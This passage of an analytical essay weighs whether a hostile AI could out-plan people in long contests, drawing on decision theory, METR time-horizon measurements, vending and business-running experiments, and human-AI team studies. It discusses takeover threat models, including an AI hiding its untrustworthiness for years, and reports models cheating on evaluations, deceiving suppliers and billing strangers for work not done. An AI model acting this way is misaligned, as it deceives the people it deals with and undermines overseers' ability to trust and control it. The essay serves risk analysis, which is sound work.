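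These are good objections to the view that an AI would want to take over, but they do little to weaken the claim that resources help with most aims. Thorstad finds it unsurprising that agents would seek power in the sense of a better position to achieve their goals. The weaker claim about resources matters here because the argument from chaos is about what an AI could do. If an AI, a company or a government had an aim for 2060, it wouldn't need to foresee 2060 to know that money, computers and friends would probably be useful then.

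### Plans that are never far wrong

Resources help in many futures, and so do some plans. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, then at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, set out a method for finding them in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The usual approach is to predict the future and then choose the best plan for it. In robust decision making, planners instead do the following:

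1. They list several plans and use a computer model to generate a large number of possible futures, without deciding which is most likely.
2. They work out each plan's regret in each future, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future.
3. They choose a plan with a small regret in nearly all the futures, and look for the ones in which it does badly.
4. They change the plan to deal with those, often by adding a rule about what to do if some warning sign appears, and go back to step 2.

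Suppose a town needs a reservoir and doesn't know how its demand for water will change. It could build a small one, a large one, or a small one on foundations strong enough for a higher dam later. The numbers are net benefits in millions of pounds, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | Demand falls | Demand stays the same | Demand doubles | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 (0) | 40 (0) | 0 (100) | 100 |
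| Large | −40 (50) | 10 (30) | 100 (0) | 50 |
| Small, with strong foundations | 0 (10) | 30 (10) | 80 (20) | 20 |

The third plan is close to the best in every future, so the town can choose it without knowing which future is coming. A planner who trusted a single forecast would never choose it, because in each future some other plan is better.

The table also shows what a perfect forecast would be worth. If the three futures are equally likely and the town has thought only of the first two plans, its better choice is the large reservoir, which has an average regret of about £27 million, so a perfect forecast would save the town that much on average. Once somebody thinks of the strong foundations, the average regret drops to about £13 million and the forecast is worth half as much, because a good robust plan can partly replace foresight.

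This weakens step 3 of the argument from chaos, but it doesn't clearly favour AI. Intelligence helps in inventing the third plan and finding the futures in which it would fail, even without knowing which future will happen. An AI could probably examine more plans and more futures than a committee. But people invented the method and carry it out with ordinary computers, and a robust plan makes an opponent's better forecasts less valuable.

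The method has weaknesses that matter more in a contest than for a water company. A plan can be robust only against futures that someone has thought of or a model has generated. An opponent will look for the future in which the plan does worst and try to bring it about, so the largest regret becomes more important than the average. Robust plans also give up some of the highest rewards. If a hundred firms each gamble everything on a different view of the future, one of them will probably be right and beat the cautious firm, even though nobody could have picked it in advance. In a market where the winner takes nearly everything, a firm that would come second in every future may still do badly.

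### Waiting before an irreversible choice

The strong foundations are valuable because they let the town decide later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of benefit in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They showed that when land can't be restored after it is built on, the prospect of learning more gives even a planner who doesn't mind risk a reason to wait.

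Suppose developing a valley would earn 10 this decade and 50 the next. If the valley stays wild, it earns nothing this decade. In the next, it will be worth either 100, because one of its plants yields a valuable drug, or nothing. The two outcomes are equally likely, and biologists will know in ten years which is true.

| Policy | This decade | Next decade, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 10 | 50 | 60 |
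| Keep it wild whatever happens | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | ½ × 100 + ½ × 50 = 75 | 75 |

Someone who compared only the first two policies would develop the valley now. Waiting is better than either, and its option value, the value of being free to decide after the news arrives, is 75 − 50 = 25.

The planner who waits makes no forecast about the drug. Waiting becomes more valuable as uncertainty grows, even though distant forecasts get worse. If the wild valley's two possible values were closer together, at 70 and 30 with the same average of 50, the option value would be only 10.

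Intelligence still matters because the planner has to interpret new evidence. If q is the probability that the planner reads the biologists' evidence correctly, waiting is worth 25 + 50q in total. That is 75 for a planner who is always right, 65 for one who is right 80 per cent of the time and 55 for one who is right 60 per cent of the time. The third planner would do better to develop the valley now, which is worth 60. The better a planner judges evidence when it arrives, the more they gain by leaving decisions open, and a poor judge may do better by committing early. The advantage of good judgement lasts as long as there are decisions to make, and it depends on understanding the present rather than the distant future.

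Waiting fails when useful information comes too late or the option doesn't last. If another company can buy the valley next year, waiting may mean losing it. Rivals often force one another to commit before they know enough, which is one reason countries in an arms race build weapons they would rather have thought about for longer.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A club player who sits down against Stockfish can be almost certain of losing and have very little idea how. Predicting every move would require playing as well as Stockfish does. Predicting the result requires only a rough idea of the difference in strength. By the standard formula for chess ratings, a player with a lead of d points should score an average of

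1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 1,000 points gives 0.997. The formula contains nothing about openings or sacrifices. It works because a stronger player can win in a huge number of ways and, if one of them fails, can usually find another.

Chaos rules out detailed forecasts of how a thirty-year contest will unfold, but it may still be possible to predict who will win, and the winner doesn't need to have foreseen the course. In the betting example, the better forecaster has an 89 per cent chance of being richer after a thousand bets, even though nobody could list in advance the bets that would make the difference.

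Sometimes we can make such a prediction in a setting as open-ended as the world economy. If two investment funds hold the same shares but one charges 1 per cent a year more, its investors will have about 26 per cent less after thirty years (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). We can predict this without knowing anything about future wars, inventions or share prices, because the extra fee takes the same percentage every year, whatever else happens.

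Few advantages are as dependable as collecting a fee. We know how strong chess engines are because they have played enormous numbers of games under fixed rules, but there is no such rating for running a country. Outside chess, the losing side may also be able to change the rules, bring in allies or switch the AI off. Napoleon won most of his battles, but his enemies kept forming coalitions until they beat him. An AI with a clear record of winning at business might similarly lose its advantage once governments decided it was winning too much.

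Chance matters more when a contest has few rounds. Someone with a 55 per cent chance of winning each round has about an 84 per cent chance of winning the best of 101 and a 99.9 per cent chance of winning the best of 1,001. Skill that almost guarantees success over many small contests may therefore be worth little in one large one. An AI that spent years earning money and making allies would be playing many rounds. If it then tried to seize power in one attempt, it would be playing a single round, though the resources and allies it had gathered might greatly improve its odds.

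## AI agents on long tasks, and against people with AI tools

To get ahead by many small gains, an agent has to work sensibly for months without losing track of what it is doing. AI systems can now finish some jobs that take a person a week, which was far beyond them a year ago. How much we can infer from this about long-range strategy depends on what makes a long job hard.

### How long a task AI can finish

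METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, pays experienced professionals to do computing tasks and times them. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a task takes a person, then finds the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. METR calls this length the agent's "time horizon", though it measures how much work a task involves, not how far ahead anyone has to plan or predict. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. A typical long task is debugging a complicated program, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

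*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, the best model METR had measured by January 2026, had a task length of about five hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The next version, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working year is about fifty times as long as a working week, so at that rate AI would be able to finish year-long tasks in about 20 months.

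The task lengths are rough estimates. For Claude Opus 4.6, the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set took people 16 hours or more. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its task length was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

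The growth rate is more dependable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The estimate for a single task could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that a tenfold increase in task length was much easier for AI from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

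Agents do worse in real jobs than their test scores suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from test scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. For an 80 per cent chance of success, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Epoch AI tried six models on work its own staff do, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). METR says a likely reason for such gaps is that its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

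### Long work in a predictable setting

A task can take far more work than another and still be far more predictable. A programmer may need a year to write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a computer. But the programmer can test each part on the day it is finished, and the rules of the language don't change in response to the work. Bidding for a house at auction takes five minutes, but the outcome depends on what several strangers will do.

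Like the compiler, most of METR's tasks involve writing software to a specification. Barak and Edelman class this as short-term work, however many hours it takes, so their argument doesn't imply that AI would fail at it. The rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete refutes the view that AI would always lose track of a long job, but it doesn't test whether AI's advantage shrinks in chaotic settings.

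METR's November update also included work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results look like the pattern Barak and Edelman expected, with AI strong on work that people can check and weaker on other work. However, grading a philosophical argument doesn't require long-range forecasting. The models may be weak here because they have had little suitable training, in which case the weakness could disappear without any improvement in long-range forecasting.

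### How mistakes add up

Even in a perfectly predictable setting, a long job gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent does each step correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, its mistakes are independent, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the job. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If the agent notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, only one step in 10,000 leaves an uncorrected mistake, and the chance of completing all 1,000 steps without one rises to 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90.

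| Steps | Chance of success, no repairs | Chance of success, nine mistakes in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% |

With repairs, the agent can do jobs ten times as long at the same success rate, though it predicts no further ahead than before. It acts closed-loop, using feedback to correct itself as a thermostat does. How many mistakes it can repair depends on how soon they show. A programming error may make a test fail within seconds, and a shop that charges too much may notice by the evening, but a firm that enters the wrong market may not find out for years.

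The assumption that mistakes are independent is too simple. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a task length of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If each attempt were like a coin toss, all six would have the same result on only about 3 per cent of tasks (2 × 0.5⁶). So most of GPT-5's failures were on tasks it couldn't do at all, where more attempts by the same model would not have helped.

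### Running a shop

Running a shop tests strategy better than programming does, because customers, suppliers and competitors are harder to predict than a computer. In 2025 Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of businesses, published *Vending-Bench*, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, although some of its runs went badly wrong. The one person who tried the same simulation finished with $844, but had no preparation and played for only five hours, so the result is weak evidence of what a good shopkeeper could do.

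Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder. The agent again starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, stocks the vending machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

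GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, and the best score has risen by about $822 for every month of AI development. By Andon Labs' estimate, a good strategy could earn around $63,000, so models still have plenty of room to improve. In a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location and can undercut one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results for three models in both settings:

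| Model | Average final balance, alone | Average final balance, competing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four competitive games. Competition reduced every model's balance, but the strongest one still finished well ahead. Four games are too few to show how its lead would change over a longer contest.

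Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, but it rewards short-term skill. Andon Labs found that the best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and were good at getting low prices from suppliers. An agent can do both by handling one week well and then the next. The designers wrote the rules for the weather, customers and suppliers, and these rules don't allow for surprises such as a new kind of shop that makes vending machines obsolete.

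Real shops have gone less well. In 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* let Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Claude passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Newer models with better tools later did better. But Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded another AI-run vending machine to give away all its stock, which bankrupted it. The article also describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco as having no customers and losing money fast. A Stockholm café had a more promising start under an AI manager called Mona, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

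In late November 2026, Andon Labs let three of the strongest models start businesses. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five businesses, with $1,000 for each and no human help. They could advertise, take payments and create further agents, but they couldn't send unsolicited messages. All 15 businesses lost money. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales and a loss of about $2,740. Claude made 11 of the sales and lost an average of $203 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent so little.

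Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar experiment that had gone worse in September. Seven models were each given $300 and a computer and told to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had earned nothing. One model, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and another chose to sleep for over 40 hours.

Neither experiment included human founders for comparison, and most people would struggle to make a new business profitable in three days. The failures also don't support the view that AI is weakest over long horizons, because three days is a short horizon and billing strangers for work that was never done would be a bad decision even in a predictable economy.

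### Training for a distant reward

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour tends to earn a reward as the model attempts a task. Barak and Edelman's Claim 4 is that this training signal may fade exponentially as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. The agent will complete 37 per cent of its attempts at a 100-step task. At 1,000 steps, it will complete only about one attempt in 23,000, which leaves it almost no successes to learn from.

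The chance of a dead end is fixed in the calculation, but training reduces it. Once the agent meets a dead end on only one step in 1,000, it also completes 37 per cent of the 1,000-step attempts. Developers can reach that rate by starting with shorter tasks or by rewarding partial progress. They can also start with a language model trained on many accounts of how people do such jobs, so that it sometimes succeeds from the start.

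In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), Hilton, Tang and Schulman measured a different cost of long horizons. They trained an agent to name handwritten digits and varied how many later rewards counted towards each answer, although those rewards had nothing to do with it. The amount of experience the agent needed was roughly

a + b · h,

where h is the horizon and a and b are constants. Each irrelevant reward adds about the same amount of noise, and the agent needs proportionally more examples to average it out. Doubling the horizon therefore at most doubles the training required.

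Their task has no dead ends, because a wrong answer doesn't affect the next digit. The result suggests that working out which action led to the reward needn't become exponentially harder as the horizon grows. It doesn't show that an untrained agent can reach a distant reward, which is the difficulty Barak and Edelman describe.

Experience since 2025 counts against a strong version of Claim 4. In 2022, Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. It has since produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research.

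Slow feedback is a serious obstacle even if the cost of training grows only in proportion to the horizon. Suppose one strategy succeeds 52 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, a developer would need about 10,000 trials of each to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. A developer can run that many coding attempts in parallel overnight, but nobody can try 10,000 industrial policies and wait a decade for the results of each.

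An AI might instead learn long-range judgement from other people's experience. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker takes in roughly two million tokens (fragments of words) a year through reading and listening, and they expect future models to train on a trillion. A worker would need 500,000 years to take in that much, though the essay's own figure is five million. The training text would cover the fate of thousands of firms, wars and reforms, far more than any statesman has studied. But the records can't show what would have followed from a different decision, and the people who wrote them already knew the outcome.

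### Copying what works

Even if AI became good at long campaigns, people could remain in control by using AI tools to keep up with it. Barak and Edelman compare an all-AI firm with one whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers, so both firms have similar tools.

Christiano made a more general argument for parity in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a game theory argument that the second player in the board game Hex can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could adopt it and be a move ahead. Christiano imagines that people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and hostile AIs control the other 1 per cent. If the AIs find a good way to turn their share into lasting influence, people can do the same with each of their 99 shares, and should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence.

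This argument doesn't depend on long forecasts, because people can wait to see which of an AI's methods work and then copy them. If an AI's resources grow by 10 per cent a month and a human-led rival of the same initial size copies each improvement three months later, the rival stays about 25 per cent smaller (1/1.1³ ≈ 0.75). If the rival instead grew more slowly every month, the percentage gap would keep widening.

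People have to see the strategy to copy it, though, and a secret one may succeed before they do. They also need tools as good as the AI's that serve them faithfully. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating suggests that developers can't yet take that faithfulness for granted. The three models that Andon Labs compared also deceived suppliers. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

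Some strategies are useful only to an AI. People need food, clean air and freedom from disease, while an AI needs mainly electricity and computers. An AI could threaten to release a deadly virus, but the same threat wouldn't work against an AI, because it can't fall ill.

Defenders don't always need to copy an attack. Barak and Edelman suggest that people could use AI to write far more software with a mathematical proof that it is secure. A hostile AI skilled at hacking would then find fewer weaknesses to exploit. They also point out that, besides teaching good values, society restrains bad actors by locking doors and punishing crimes. They think AI researchers have paid too little attention to the equivalents of these measures for AI.

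People may also have an advantage in trust. Lenders, voters and business partners might prefer a human-led organisation to an equally able AI that is accountable to nobody. The business experiments give this some support. Email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 because it sent so many messages, and Grok 4.5 sent so much spam to job seekers that one complained publicly. An AI with such a reputation would struggle to find allies for a twenty-year plan. But this advantage depends on others recognising that they are dealing with an untrustworthy AI, and a more careful one might hide this by behaving impeccably for years or hiring a person to sign its contracts.

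### When the person slows the team down

A human-led team may be slower than an all-AI team even if both have the same tools. Suppose a project needs nine days of work that AI can do and one day for a manager to review it. If AI does the work 100 times faster, the project takes 1.09 days. If AI also does the review 100 times faster, the project takes 0.1 days, so the all-AI team is almost eleven times faster. Better AI would hardly help the human-led team, because the manager's review already takes up more than nine-tenths of its time. The team can speed up by reviewing less, but then it leaves more of the decisions to AI.

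Speed matters a good deal for hacking or trading, but little for a decision that takes effect over ten years. An AI could also work in large numbers. The 50 million geniuses in Amodei's imagined country would not need to be recruited, since they could be copies of a few models with the same training. Copies would probably coordinate more easily than strangers do, but they would also share weaknesses. GPT-5 always failed at a third of the tasks near its limit. If a model always fails at certain tasks, a million copies of it will too, and an opponent who discovers one such weakness can use it against all of them.

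A person can also make an AI's decisions worse. Suppose an AI chooses correctly between two options 90 per cent of the time, a person does so 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34 per cent of decisions, and the AI will be right in 79 per cent of those cases. If the person has the final say, they will do better than the AI alone only if they settle more than 79 per cent of the disagreements correctly. If the AI improves to 99 per cent, it will be right in about 98 per cent of disagreements, so the person will have to judge very accurately when to overrule it.

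In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. Chess programs then jumped in strength after Google DeepMind introduced its program AlphaZero in 2017. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since then, and they presume that the human partner would now be superfluous. Business and politics lack the fixed rules of chess, though, and a person may notice things there that are never entered into the computer.

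Results outside chess are mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. They also did better at creating things, such as text, than at choosing between options.

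In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored about 92. The doctors had not been trained to use it, so practice might bring their scores with GPT-4 closer to its score alone.

These experiments used older AI on short tasks with known answers, where Barak and Edelman expected AI to do best. Nobody has compared human-AI teams with AI alone over several years of running a company. The closest current evidence comes from AI research, where projects last weeks or months and nobody knows at the start which ideas will work.

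OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue. METR's finding that AI couldn't design a useful test also suggests that agents still need people to direct much of the research. For now, a team of researchers and AI agents can probably do better research than the agents alone.

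But AI is leading a growing share of the work. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study which found that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Leading a research project requires more judgement than completing a task that someone else has specified, so the division of work between AI and people has changed within a few months. It would have to change much more before AI could direct a company over a decade.

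### One more power-seeker

A hostile AI that was much better than people at week-long tasks, but no better at planning for a decade, could build its campaign out of week-long tasks and replan after each one, instead of relying on a ten-year plan. It might find flaws in software one week, sell a useful program the next, and use the income to rent more computers.

In the discussion that followed the essay, Barak replied that an AI that deceives people and seeks power, but plans no better than they do, would be one more such actor in a world that already has them. Ambitious people have always lied, made alliances and broken laws to get ahead. Others have usually stopped them from taking over everything, because no schemer is much more capable than all of his opponents together.

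This is a good reply to the idea that any power-seeking AI would automatically win. It is less reassuring about an AI with the other abilities that Barak and Edelman expect, because no human schemer has ever been far better than everyone else at hacking, engineering and marketing at once. People could match those abilities only with AI tools that reliably follow their instructions.

Human power-seekers also need other humans. A dictator's orders have no effect if soldiers refuse to carry them out, and conspirators often betray each other. An AI that could do most of its work with copies of itself would face less risk of disobedience. It would still need electricity and many computers, which for now people own, maintain and can switch off.
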